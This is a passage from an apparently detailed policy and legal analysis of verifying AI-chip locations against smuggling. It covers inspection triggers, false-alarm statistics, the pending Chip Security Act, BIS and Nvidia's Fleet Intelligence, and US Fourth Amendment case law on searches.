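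One compromise is to lower the limit in stages. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could declare sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first 10 days and those with more than 10,000 in the next 30. Inspectors would have time to prepare, but owners of smaller sites could use the delay to hide their chips.

A limit of 16 chips makes sense for a treaty that aims to stop training runs of the size described above. An export-control agency, however, mainly wants to catch shipments worth millions of dollars. At $30,000 a chip, a limit of 100 would still cover a $3 million shipment, and it would spare the agency a lot of paperwork about single servers.

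### What counts as evidence

Officials can check some registered chips without suspecting anyone. A fixed schedule is easy to run, but owners know when to have everything in place. Random selection prevents them from preparing and gives them less reason to complain that officials singled them out, which can also matter in court. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes both regular and surprise audits of production and distribution records.

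Other checks begin because something has gone wrong, and the possible triggers differ a good deal in strength:

| Trigger | Possible innocent explanation | Strength by itself |
|---|---|---|
| A missed reply | The chip has failed or the server is off | Weak |
| A reply too slow to confirm the declared address | The message took an indirect route | Weak |
| A register mismatch | A repair, or late paperwork | Moderate if the owner has no records |
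| An impossible distance | A landmark server recorded the wrong time | Strong |
| An anonymous tip | A mistake or a grudge | Depends on the detail |
| A credible report of diversion | The informant misunderstood a lawful transfer | Strong enough for prompt action |

A reply too fast for the chip's registered location is much stronger evidence than a slow reply. If a chip registered in Kuala Lumpur replies to a landmark near Shanghai in 2 ms, the chip, or at least its key, cannot be in Kuala Lumpur. If the same key is also used for a fast reply to a landmark in Singapore a minute later, someone has probably copied the key.

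Rules on moving and discarding chips can make a mismatch more informative. Under the draft treaty, governments must give 14 days' notice before anyone moves AI chips, so an unannounced move is a breach even if the chips turn up safely. A broken chip also counts as working until officials certify its destruction, so an owner could no longer explain an empty slot by saying he had thrown away a failed chip.

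Avellar and Grunewald also propose an investigation when an owner returns a chip late or damaged after a mail-in request, or when a video tour does not match the inventory. These triggers are useful because the owner has already had a chance to show the chip.

A tip is more credible when officials can confirm part of it. A message that names a warehouse, a date and ten serial numbers is much more useful than one that only says a company is smuggling chips, especially if none of the ten chips has replied since that date. Rewards would produce more tips of both kinds. Scher points to an American programme for reporting financial misconduct, which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The Chip Security Act would also require exporters to report credible signs of diversion.

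Signs that would not prove smuggling on their own, such as a new company or an odd payment, can easily justify a closer check when they appear together. In August 2025 US prosecutors charged two Chinese nationals who ran ALX Solutions, a California company. According to Morrison Foerster's summary of the allegations, the pair formed the company 20 days after BIS began to require licences for the chips they later exported. They allegedly described controlled chips as low-technology goods, sold to companies with no apparent use for them, and took payments from firms that were not listed as recipients. The company also failed a BIS end-use check in Singapore.

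Exporters have to watch for red flags before they ship. Under BIS guidance, a red flag creates a duty to inquire, and a company cannot avoid this duty by telling its sales staff not to ask questions. One useful red flag is an order too large for the building it is going to. If a buyer orders 1,000 AI chips for a building with enough power and cooling for only 100, the exporter should find out where the other 900 are going.

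### From a second measurement to a warrant

A weak trigger should lead to an inexpensive check. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using signal delay for initial detection, video inspections for periodic confirmation, and visits for high-risk exports or unexplained results. The sequence below adds separate steps for requesting an explanation and applying for a warrant. Its order and deadlines are illustrative.

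| Step | What officials do | When they go further | Where the step comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the measurement | Test again on another day and from another landmark | The chip fails again | Published designs for delay-based checks |
| Ask for an explanation | Give the owner five working days to produce records | The owner sends nothing, or the records conflict | Illustrative as a separate step |
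| Inspect by video | Ask staff to show the chip and its serial number | The chip is missing or the video looks staged | Avellar and Grunewald |
| Visit the site | Compare the chips with the register and test a sample | The owner refuses entry, or the visit produces evidence of a crime | Avellar and Grunewald |
| Apply for a warrant | Ask a judge for permission to enter or search | | Illustrative for US chip checks |

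Most cases should end early, often because a repair order explains the missing replies. If 40 chips stop replying and the repair company has no record of them, a five-minute video call could show whether the racks are empty.

Officials should not always follow the steps in order, because each request also warns the owner. If an employee reports that a lorry will collect the servers tonight, officials should try to reach the site before it does or go straight to a judge, rather than give the owner five days to explain. A reply from the wrong country also justifies skipping the early steps, once officials have ruled out a faulty landmark.

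The draft treaty's process is much shorter. A country with "credible information" about dangerous AI activity can ask the treaty's Executive Council, initially the United States and China, for a challenge inspection. The council can request more information, approve the inspection or drop the matter. If it approves, the host country must give access within 24 hours, and officials can meanwhile watch the site and examine vehicles as they leave. But the draft allows only 20 inspections a year in each country, too few to use one for every chip that fails to reply.

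For bans on AI research, Scher suggests international search warrants, perhaps approved by a judge whom the host country has accepted. He also cites the Chemical Weapons Convention as a warning, because its members can demand short-notice inspections that the host cannot refuse, but none has ever done so. Governments may hesitate to force an inspection even when the rules allow it, so an effective system has to settle most cases before that point.

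### One million chips and a thousand false alarms

Even a very accurate test produces many false alarms when few chips are missing. Suppose, for illustration, that a register lists one million chips. A remote test flags 90 per cent of the diverted chips, but also wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the chips that are where they should be.

If *N* is the number of chips, *D* the number diverted, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are correct is:

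*dD* / (*dD* + *f*(*N* − *D*))

| | 5,000 chips diverted | 100 chips diverted |
|---|---|---|
| Diverted chips flagged | 4,500 | 90 |
| Other chips flagged | 995 | About 1,000 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 82% | 8% |
| Diverted chips missed | 500 | 10 |

The test is equally accurate in both cases, but its flags are less reliable in the second because there are far fewer diverted chips, while the number of false alarms hardly changes. With these rates, a flag is more likely to be right than wrong only if more than about 1,110 of the million chips have been diverted.

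Weekly tests would produce about 52,000 false alarms a year. If each took an official one hour to resolve, the agency would need more than 30 full-time staff for this alone. A single flag with an 8 per cent chance of being correct would be weak grounds for a visit, let alone a warrant.

A second test would greatly reduce false flags if its errors were independent of the first test's. Of the 100 diverted chips, 81 would fail both tests, along with only about one of the other chips, so nearly 99 per cent of the chips that failed both would be diverted. In practice the errors are often related, because an indirect internet route would affect both tests. The second test should therefore use a different landmark or a different method, such as video.

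The assumed false-alarm rate may also be too low. If staff everywhere replaced 0.45 per cent of chips a year, as at the Illinois research centre, a register of one million chips would have about 375 replacements a month. If owners report replacements monthly, up to 375 listed chips could fail to reply to a test only because they had been replaced. At Fist and Grunewald's rate of 5 per cent, that number would be about 4,200, roughly four times the 1,000 false alarms in the example. A missed reply would then have to count as a weaker trigger for a closer check than a reply from the wrong place.

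Slow replies would be an even bigger problem. If the strictest distance limit failed to clear half of the correctly declared chips, as Brass and Aarne's rough test suggests it might, flagging those chips would produce about 500,000 false alarms. When the agency can't confirm a location, it should seek a better measurement, and it should flag only results that are hard to explain innocently.

Grouping flags by site makes them much more useful. Suppose the million chips are spread evenly over 1,000 sites, and a smuggler has taken all 100 diverted chips from one of them. If false alarms are random, an ordinary site has one flag on average, and only about four ordinary sites have five or more. The smuggler's site has about 91 flags. If officials visit every site with at least ten, they will almost certainly visit only the smuggler's. Since a tenth of that site's chips are missing, a random sample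 of 59 would then expose the loss more than 99 per cent of the time.

The number of flagged chips that triggers a closer check should depend on the size of the site. A data centre with 100,000 chips would have about 100 false alarms in every round, so ten flags there would not justify a closer check. In a cluster of 16 chips, two random false alarms would occur in the same round only about once in 8,000 rounds.

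False alarms also cluster, because chips at a site share power and network connections. A damaged cable could keep 1,000 chips from replying. Grouping helps here too, since officials can make one telephone call instead of opening 1,000 files, and ask whether the site's other computers lost their connection at the same time. If so, a cable fault is the likely cause. If only the most valuable AI servers stopped replying, officials should ask to see them that day.

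A careful smuggler could avoid this by taking one chip from each of 100 sites. Those sites would average about two flags instead of one, too small a difference to notice. But smugglers usually need a company to buy or resell the chips, so officials should also group flags by current owner, previous owner and distributor. If all 100 chips had passed through the same distributor, about 90 of its chips would be flagged, wherever they were supposed to be. Officials could see this pattern only if the register kept the names of past owners after each sale.

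## Who may demand a check under current and pending rules

If most of the chips sold by one distributor have stopped responding, officials will want to read its sales records and visit its warehouse. BIS can already demand the records from a company in the United States, but it needs permission to enter a warehouse in Singapore. The Chip Security Act, which Congress was close to passing in December 2026, would require exporters to ensure that their chips can be checked after delivery. Meanwhile, Nvidia has begun to require checks in its contracts with some customers.

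### What BIS can demand now

The Commerce Department's enforcement powers over exports are in 50 U.S.C. 4820, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Officials may:

- require, inspect and obtain records and other information from anyone subject to the Act
- issue a subpoena, which is a formal order to testify or hand over documents
- inspect a buyer before granting a licence, and verify goods after shipment
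- inspect, search, detain and seize controlled goods, as well as vehicles, ships or aircraft that they believe are carrying illegal exports
- execute warrants and make arrests

The statute uses both "inspect" and "search" but defines neither. Its provisions on records and visits to buyers refer to inspecting and verifying, while "search" appears in the power over goods and vehicles, next to the powers to detain and seize. An officer who reads the label on a crate at an American port and one who opens the crate to examine the servers can both rely on that power, so the statute does not require them to settle which of them is searching. The distinction matters under the Fourth Amendment, because Congress cannot authorise a search that the Constitution forbids.

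Under the Export Administration Regulations, officials may inspect goods that a company has declared for export to verify that they match the export filing. Exporters must keep records of their transactions for five years and produce them on request. If a company in the United States refuses, the Bureau of Industry and Security can issue a subpoena, but it has to ask a federal court to enforce the subpoena, and the company can raise its objections there.

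BIS uses its power to verify goods after shipment to conduct end-use checks abroad. American officers have no right of entry in another country, so these checks depend on the consent of the host government and the buyer. BIS can still put pressure on a buyer who wants more chips, because if it cannot complete a check, it can refuse later licences or add the company to its Unverified List of foreign parties whose honesty it could not confirm. Sellers cannot use licence exceptions to ship to a listed company.

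BIS can also set conditions when it grants an export licence. The Congressional Budget Office's cost estimate *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) notes that exporters cannot presume BIS will approve a licence application. An exporter who wants a licence may therefore have to accept that the chips will stay at a named address, that the buyer will report its inventory and that officials may visit. BIS already attaches conditions to licences for the older AI chips that it allows into China.

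The Data Center Validated End User programme is the closest thing in current law to routine chip inspection. An approved data centre files regular inventory reports and agrees in writing to visits by US officials. In return, it can receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment. The programme is voluntary, so a company set up to smuggle chips would not apply.

### Which chips the Chip Security Act covers

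In June 2026 Bill Huizenga, a Republican congressman from Michigan, offered the text of the Chip Security Act as an addition to the House's annual defence bill. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) would cover AI chips for data centres and the servers that contain them, both identified by export classification number. It would exclude ordinary central processors, network switches and anything that its maker neither designs nor markets for data centres, so a gaming card would be exempt however fast it was.

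Within a year of the Act becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered product exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to make it possible to verify reliably whether the product has gone illegally to a "destination of concern". That means a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or any other country that Commerce names.

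The requirement applies when a chip moves. A server that reached Malaysia in 2025 and stays with the same owner would not need a mechanism, but it probably would if the owner sold it to another Malaysian company.

### Four ways to comply

Despite its name, a chip security mechanism does not have to be part of the chip. The text accepts:

- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site
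- periodic statements that all the chips are accounted for, from a company with US headquarters, one of its subsidiaries or another organisation that Commerce considers reliable
- location checks in which the chip answers a trusted landmark server, using secure software or firmware
- any other method that Commerce decides can show with "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the product to a destination of concern

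Commerce may combine methods and vary them by region and company. For example, it could accept a written statement from a large American cloud company for its own data centre in Johor, but demand both landmark checks and audits from a new cloud company in Hanoi.

The bill's "attestations" are written statements by a company, unlike cryptographic attestation, in which the chip signs a reply. A US-headquartered company must certify that it keeps continuous and secure control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. This condition is sensible because a company that keeps control of its chips usually knows where they are. However, the bill's literal wording applies it only to American companies and their subsidiaries. Commerce would have to write an equivalent condition into its rule for the other organisations it may approve.

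Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or unannounced, so an owner could prepare for them. Rehman claims no legal training but is right about how inspections work. The Act does not forbid surprise audits, though, so Commerce could require them without any change to the law.

### When the checks would start

If the President signed the June text on 20 December 2026, its deadlines would fall on these dates:

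| Time after signature | Latest date | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 210 days | 18 July 2027 | Commerce tells Congress which methods it plans to propose |
| 270 days | 16 September 2027 | Commerce publishes a draft rule |
| One year | 20 December 2027 | Commerce issues the final rule and requires mechanisms |
| Two years | 20 December 2028 | Commerce reports on possible improvements, and does so again in each of the next three years |
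| Up to four years | 20 December 2030 | Commerce requires any improvements it has chosen from the first report |

Rehman considers this far too slow and wants the public to press Commerce to act sooner, as the text would allow. A year is short for a federal rule that has to work in dozens of countries, but a scheme like the one alleged in the Super Micro case can move large numbers of servers in a few weeks.

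The first rule can require only techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the date of enactment. If engineers solved the problem in mid-2027 of getting fast signed replies near the Chinese border, Commerce would probably have to wait for the later round of improvements to require their solution.

The June text also ties the requirement to the methods Commerce recommends in its report to Congress. Under the version the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March, which Rehman quotes, Commerce would have had to require verification "to the maximum extent practicable". The June wording would make it easier for Commerce to do little if it wanted to.

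### Reports of diversion

Under the June text, Commerce's final rule "may" require companies to tell BIS when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not gone to a destination of concern. The committee's version would make this duty compulsory. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, a Reuters explainer from December, describes the bill as requiring chipmakers to notify the government of suspected diversion.

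The definition of a failure to confirm also matters. If it included every reply too slow to confirm a chip's location, honest owners would flood BIS with reports. The text gives companies "reasonable time" to verify or repair the mechanism before they must report, and Commerce could use that period to make them repeat the measurement or send someone to check the chip in person.

The duty also does not cover every chip moved in breach of its licence. Moving a chip licensed for Malaysia to Thailand breaches the licence, but Thailand is not under a US arms embargo. Unless Commerce added Thailand to the list, the owner could still pass the bill's test.

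### Commerce's power to verify

The June text would allow Commerce to verify the ownership and location of any covered product abroad "in a manner the Secretary determines appropriate". This power would cover products that companies have already exported, including older chips that are not required to have a mechanism. Commerce could ask for a video call, send a challenge over the network or request a visit, but it could not force its way into a foreign building.

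Commerce could also keep a record of every covered product abroad, with its location and current user. This would effectively be a chip register, though the text does not require Commerce to create one. Rehman thinks Commerce should, partly because such records could later help verify a treaty.

Commerce could demand information for the record from anyone involved in a chip's design, manufacture, sale, distribution, export or physical security. A data centre's landlord or security contractor might have to say which machines are in the building, even if it has never held an export licence. The Congressional Budget Office treats this as a new legal duty on private companies, but expects them to already have the information and compliance to cost them less than $214 million a year in total.

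Under the same estimate, BIS would get the equivalent of 10 more full-time employees at an average of $240,000 a year each, or $12 million in total up to 2031. They would write the regulations, process licences, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. Fist and Grunewald's inspection programme alone would need more than three times as many people. The bill therefore relies on companies to do most of the checking, and BIS would need more money to find out whether they do it honestly.

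Breaking the new rules would violate the Export Control Reform Act, whose criminal penalties include up to 20 years in prison. Commerce could waive the requirements if it decided that they unduly burdened American competitiveness, that they were inconsistent with national security, and that its other powers had not solved the problem of competing foreign chips. It would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative analysis.

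### What the bill leaves out

The June text does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch, which would let someone disable a chip remotely, or geofencing, which would stop a chip from working outside an approved area. Nor does it direct Commerce to require location checks that need physical hardware changes. These clauses limit what the bill orders but do not forbid the features. The text also preserves Commerce's other enforcement powers, so it gives companies no guarantee against a kill switch.

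The bill's requirements would not apply to chips in the United States, so American data centres would not have to answer location checks and most of the bill's everyday operation would not raise Fourth Amendment questions. But some smugglers buy their chips in the United States. Prosecutors allege that the owners of ALX Solutions in California exported chips without the required licences, and people who ignore the licence rules will not add a security mechanism before shipping. The bill would help in such cases mainly if chipmakers put the same software on every chip they sell, including those sold in the United States.

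### How the bill changed

Huizenga and seven other members from both parties introduced the *Chip Security Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) on 15 May 2025. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a marked-up revision from that July, shows what the drafters began to change.

| | Early text, 2025 | Huizenga's text, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the first mechanisms | 180 days, changed to one year in July | One year |
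| What a mechanism must do | Verify location | Show whether a chip has gone illegally to a destination of concern |
| Reports to BIS | Licence holders must report credible information about a wrong location, a wrong user or tampering | Commerce may require reports when a mechanism cannot rule out diversion |
| Who must supply information for the record | Licence holders | Anyone from the designer to the company guarding the site |
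| Methods to study for later | Include workload verification and ways to alter smuggled chips | Tamper prevention, and others that Commerce chooses |

Workload verification means checking what a chip is computing. Removing it from the list makes the bill easier to defend as a check on identity and location, although Commerce could still study workload verification under the general wording. The July revision also changed the requirement that chips be "outfitted with" mechanisms to a requirement that they be "secured by" them. The new words allow the non-technical methods, since an audit can secure a chip without adding anything to it.

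Companies gained time and a choice of methods from these changes. On the other hand, more of them could have to answer Commerce's questions.

### From committee to the defence bill

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors announced the Super Micro charges. The vote was 42 to 0, according to Rep. Bill Huizenga's office (*UNANIMOUS*). The committee's chairman, Brian Mast, said Americans needed confidence that exported chips would not reach the Chinese military (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026).

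Few bills pass Congress on their own, so supporters tried to attach this one to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. *Tech* (2026), from Sen. Jim Banks's office, reports that by mid-July senators planned to include it in a package of agreed changes to the Senate's version, along with two other chip export bills. The technology industry opposed all three. The Senate's defence bill then stalled because Democrats objected to its cost and to the war with Iran. BillTrack50 records that on 23 July the Senate withdrew the motion to take up the bill.

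On 29 October, the New York Times reported that US intelligence officials had concluded that a former Megaspeed executive close to Jensen Huang was a Chinese intelligence asset. Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November and returned 11 days later. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) links the episode to a bipartisan push for stricter controls in the defence bill.

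On 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include the three chip bills in the defence package. Unnamed people told the journalist Maggie Eastland that his was the last approval the bills needed, that the bills had changed very little in the negotiations, and that congressional leaders expected to release the package within days. Both chambers still had to pass it and the President had to sign it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the Chip Security Act was likely to become law, but it did not yet impose a duty on anybody.

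### Whether chipmakers can do it

The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026. It argued that the requirements were new, untested and possibly unworkable, as Infobae reports in Spanish from an MIT Technology Review article. The bill's sponsors had said since May 2025 that the necessary technology already existed.

One of them, Representative Bill Foster of Illinois, described Nvidia's view differently to MIT Technology Review. He said the company's representatives had told him in private technical discussions that they could of course do it, but had never put this in writing. Nvidia did not confirm his account or respond to requests for comment. Foster said he had not asked why the company did not adopt tracking voluntarily if it was technically possible.

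Foster's story is second-hand and comes from a supporter of the bill, and it may contradict the trade group less directly than it seems to. An engineer could be right that Nvidia can build software to report a chip's location, but that does not establish that the software would detect an owner's attempt to fake the location. In that sense, the trade group is right to call delay-based checks untested.

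The objection is much weaker against the bill as a whole. A company that cannot make landmark checks work can propose audits or inventories, which are old methods. Commerce can require only techniques that are feasible when the bill becomes law. The more serious risk is that Commerce accepts an easy method that does not work, such as audits on dates the owner knows in advance.

Nvidia also argued in October that tracking would address a small problem, because authorities and journalists had found only an insignificant amount of diversion compared with the computing capacity China already had. That claim was hard to reconcile with the sums in the Super Micro indictment, and by December Huang had conceded that smuggling was happening.

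### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 as an optional tool for customers with chips in several data centres. The customer installs an agent, a small program that runs on each server and sends readings to a service Nvidia hosts. According to Nvidia's launch announcement, the readings include power use, temperature, errors, software settings and how busy the chips are. The customer's staff can see them on one screen and spot problems such as an overheating rack.

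Fleet Intelligence uses the same agent to locate chips and to monitor how hot and how busy they are. A regulator that adopted the system unchanged would be relying on one that collects more data than a location check requires. Nvidia said at launch that the agent could read information but not change a chip's settings.

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use the tool. These are "neoclouds", which specialise in renting out AI chips. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the tool would verify which chips they have and where, for Commerce Department audits. Nvidia also said it would check customers' sites after delivery to make sure the chips were still there.

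Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs by then, according to Nvidia, which is enough to show that the software runs at scale. That is only about 0.5 per cent of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Epoch AI counted worldwide, though that count includes other makers' chips. Until November, customers chose whether to install the software, and those with smuggled chips had a strong reason not to. The coverage figure therefore can't be used to estimate how many diverted chips the tool would find.

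Requiring neoclouds to use the software should help, since Megaspeed was a cloud company. But a distributor with boxed servers in a warehouse is not a neocloud, and for those chips Nvidia's planned site visits may matter more than the software.

### A duty to Nvidia and a duty to the government

A cloud company in Johor that has agreed to run Fleet Intelligence has promised Nvidia that it will do so. If the company removes the agent, Nvidia can stop supplying it or use any other remedy the contract allows, but BIS cannot fine the company for breaking that promise. TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* notes that Nvidia has not disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or what happens to customers who refuse.

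If BIS made the same software a condition of the export licence, removing it could violate US export law. BIS could then impose a penalty, revoke the licence and refer the case to prosecutors. The company could no longer end the matter by finding another supplier.

| Who asks | What they can ask for | What they can do if the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| BIS, from a company in the United States | Export records | Issue a subpoena and ask a court to enforce it |
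| BIS, from a foreign buyer | An end-use check | Refuse licences or add the buyer to a restricted list |
| BIS, from an approved data centre | Inventory reports and visits | Withdraw the approval |
| Commerce, if the June text becomes law | Information for a record of exported chips | Use the penalties in export law |
| Nvidia, from a customer | Fleet Intelligence and a site check | Stop sales and enforce the contract |

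Contracts such as Nvidia's also bind only the company that signed them, so a later buyer owes Nvidia nothing unless each seller passes the duty on. Export controls still apply to each new owner. Since most diversion seems to happen several sales after Nvidia's own, a legal duty covers the people most likely to be smuggling, at least formally.

A contract can still work faster than a law. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, the month of the government's site visit, without first having to prove a violation. Nvidia can also change its terms for every new order without waiting a year for a federal rule. But the company earns money from the customers it is supposed to refuse, and no outsider can make it enforce its own contract.

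The two kinds of duty can overlap in a single check. US export regulations forbid making false statements to BIS, whether directly or through someone else. If the company in Johor sent Nvidia a false inventory for a BIS audit, and Nvidia passed it on, the company could have broken US law as well as its contract.

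## When reading an identifier or a location is a search in US law

A company that agrees to run Nvidia's tracking software cannot bring a Fourth Amendment claim against Nvidia, because the amendment limits only governments and those acting for them. If BIS collects the same serial numbers and locations, the company can argue in court that the agency has carried out a search. This matters mainly for chips in the United States, such as those in a data centre or on their way to a port, because foreign companies have little or no constitutional protection abroad.

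### Two tests for a search

American courts treat an official act as a search if it meets either of two tests. *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) summarises both.

Under the older test, officials conduct a search when they physically intrude on someone's person, premises or belongings to obtain information. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), officers attached a GPS tracker to a suspect's car. The Supreme Court held that this was a search because the officers had intruded on his property to find out where he went, even though the tracker did no damage.

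The other test comes from *Katz v. United States* (1967), in which FBI agents recorded a man's calls with a device on the outside of a public telephone booth. The Court held that this was a search even though the agents had not entered the booth. Under this test, officials conduct a search if they intrude on something that a person expects to keep private and society accepts that expectation as reasonable.

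The Fourth Amendment forbids only unreasonable searches and seizures. In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), a ruling on phone location records, the U.S. Supreme Court majority restated the rule that officials looking for evidence of a crime usually need a warrant. To issue one, a judge must find a fair probability that the evidence is in the place to be searched. The warrant rule has exceptions, including some for regulated businesses. If an act is neither a search nor a seizure, the amendment does not require officials to justify it.

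No US court appears to have decided whether reading an AI chip's identifier or location is a search. The Congressional Research Service discusses chatbot records and licence-plate cameras, but no case about chips. Lawyers therefore have to argue from cases about cars, stereos and phones.

### A car's number and a stereo's number

In 1981 two New York police officers stopped Benigno Class for speeding and driving with a cracked windscreen. After he got out, one officer looked for the car's vehicle identification number (VIN), a code unique to each vehicle. Papers on the dashboard were covering it, so the officer reached in to move them and saw the handle of a gun under the driver's seat.

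In *New York v. Class* (1986), the U.S. Supreme Court considered reading a car's vehicle identification number (VIN) separately from reaching into the car to uncover it. It held that the driver, Class, had no reasonable expectation of privacy in the VIN, even though papers covered it. Governments regulate cars heavily and use VINs for recalls, insurance and catching thieves, so drivers must expect officials to check them occasionally. Federal law also requires the VIN to be readable through the windscreen.

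But the inside of the car was still protected, so reaching in was a search. The Court allowed it without a warrant because the intrusion was small, the officers had seen two traffic offences, and sending Class back to move the papers himself could have put the gun within his reach.

*Arizona v. Hicks* (1987) began when someone fired a shot through the floor of a flat and injured a man below. Police went in to look for the gunman. One officer noticed expensive stereo equipment, suspected that it was stolen, and moved some of it to read the serial numbers. He phoned them in and learned that the turntable had come from an armed robbery.

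The U.S. Supreme Court held that copying the numbers was not a seizure, because it did not meaningfully interfere with Hicks's possession of the equipment. Moving the equipment, however, was a search, separate from the search for the gunman, and the officer lacked the probable cause he needed for it. Oregon State University's *Exceptions to the Warrants Rule* reprints the passage in which the Court distinguished looking at an object from moving it "even a few inches." Moving the equipment was a search even though it uncovered only serial numbers, and not letters or photographs.

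In both cases, what the officer did to reach the number was a search. An agency therefore cannot defend a check just by saying that its officers read only serial numbers.

### Labels on a server

Suppose the operator of the server hall in Ohio has let a BIS officer in. Reading a label on a server's front panel is not a search, and photographing it is not a seizure. The labels on the eight chips are inside the case, so to read them she has to slide the server out and take off the lid. That is a search under *Hicks*, even if she ignores everything else inside. In a warehouse, turning a boxed server round to find its label would also be a search.

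If an employee willingly opens the server for an inspector, the company has consented and the inspector needs no warrant. A court might not count this as consent if the company agreed only because it would have been fined for refusing.

Congress could try to copy the VIN by requiring makers to print every chip's serial number on the outside of the server, so that officers could read all eight without touching anything. But servers are behind locked doors, while cars are usually on public roads, so officers would still need a lawful way into the room. The *Class* ruling also relied on how heavily governments regulate cars. The owner of AI chips in Ohio does not have to register them today, though a mandatory chip register would make the comparison with cars stronger.

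The identifier that is easiest to read without a search is also the easiest to fake, as the alleged relabelling in the Super Micro case shows. A better check is for an inspector to plug her own laptop into the server and challenge the chip to prove its identity. Without the company's consent, that is very probably a search under *Jones*, because it involves physical contact with the company's property to obtain information.

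### From beepers to phone records

The first location cases involved beepers, which are small radio transmitters. In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), police used one to follow a car from Minnesota to Wisconsin. The Court held that this was not a search, because anyone could have watched the car on public roads. A year later, in *United States v. Karo*, it held that police conduct a search when they use a beeper to learn whether an object is inside a private house.

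In *Jones*, a case about GPS tracking of a car, the Court based its decision on physical intrusion, but five justices thought that lengthy GPS tracking violated a reasonable expectation of privacy. Before GPS trackers existed, police rarely had the resources to follow one car for weeks, so people could reasonably assume that nobody was recording their every journey.

Under the third-party doctrine, people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in information they voluntarily give to a company. The Supreme Court applied this doctrine to bank records in 1976 and to dialled telephone numbers in 1979. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), it declined to apply the doctrine to seven days of phone company records showing which masts a suspect's phone had used. The Court reasoned that a phone follows its owner almost everywhere, that the records let police look back in time, and that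 people can hardly avoid creating them.

The *Chatrie* case concerned a much shorter period of location data. In May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Virginia. Police got a warrant requiring Google to produce location data for phones within 150 metres of the building around the time of the robbery. Google supplied anonymous data on 19 users, the police narrowed the list to nine and then three, and Google named those three, including Okello Chatrie. Google's Location History service had been recording his phone's position about every two minutes, to within about 20 metres.

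The government argued that two hours of data revealed too little for obtaining it to count as a search, and that Chatrie had chosen to switch the service on. On 29 June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court rejected both arguments. The majority pointed out that the recordings in *Katz* had lasted only 18 minutes, and that Google had repeatedly prompted users to turn the service on without telling them how often it would record their location. Six of the nine justices agreed that obtaining the data was a search, five of them on privacy grounds. They left the validity of the warrant to a lower court.

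### Whether *Chatrie* covers a fixed chip

The government would argue that the ruling doesn't cover chips because it protects people. The holding concerns an individual's expectation of privacy in records of his phone's location, and the ruling's examples of what such records can reveal are visits to a psychiatrist, a political rally or a criminal defence lawyer. Weekly checks on a chip installed in a rack would produce 52 records a year of the same building, and none would show where a person had been.

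A remote check is also far less precise than phone data. Even a 1 ms reply places a chip only within an area of about 70,000 square kilometres, while the phone-mast records in *Carpenter* placed a phone within an area of no more than about 10 square kilometres. A company that buys chips on condition that they answer location checks also knows what it has agreed to, unlike Google's users.

Rulings on licence-plate cameras also give the government some support. The Congressional Research Service found that federal courts have generally rejected challenges to the cameras, even though they record where people drive. But it wrote this before the *Chatrie* decision, and some judges had already warned that a sufficiently comprehensive camera network could amount to a search.

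The company could answer that the U.S. Supreme Court refused to make protection depend on "the quality or quantity of information" that officials obtain. An officer who opens a front door an inch and sees only a rug has still searched the house. The company could add that the Court in *Karo* was concerned with whether "a particular article" was indoors, not only with people, and that an AI chip is an article that nobody can see from the street. A record of 10,000 chips could also reveal trade secrets, such as where the company is building a data centre and how fast it is filling it.

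The government also could not count on the third-party doctrine if a chipmaker held the records. The UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) concludes that the decision casts serious doubt on whether the doctrine still works for digital information.

The company's argument about the rug is incomplete, though. The amount of information officials obtain is irrelevant only if they have intruded on something protected, as a house plainly is. In *Class*, the Court first decided that the VIN was not private. A company would have to show that its chip's location is private before it could rely on the rug example.

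Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed that the police had searched Chatrie's data, but in an opinion no other justice joined, he would drop the *Katz* test and decide the question under property law. He considered the location data Chatrie's property because Google's terms called it the user's own information and let him edit, export or delete it. On this view, it would not matter that a chip reveals nobody's movements, but the wording of Nvidia's contracts would matter a good deal. Customers would have a claim if they own the readings that Fleet Intelligence collects from their servers, but a much weaker one if Nvidia times the replies itself and keeps the results as its own business records.

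The government seems to have the better argument that a check is not a search when it only confirms the declared city or country of a chip in a commercial data centre. Its argument would be weaker for a researcher who keeps an AI workstation at home and switches it on when she starts work, because a log of the chip's replies would show roughly when she was home. A rule that excluded chips in private homes would avoid the hardest cases and lose very little, since large AI projects need far more chips than a home would hold.

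### Five ways to check a chip

The table applies the two tests to chips in the United States. Entering a data centre without consent is clearly a search, but the other classifications are predictions.

| What officials do | Physical intrusion | Reasonable expectation of privacy | Probable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a mandatory register that the government keeps | No | Very weak | Not a search |
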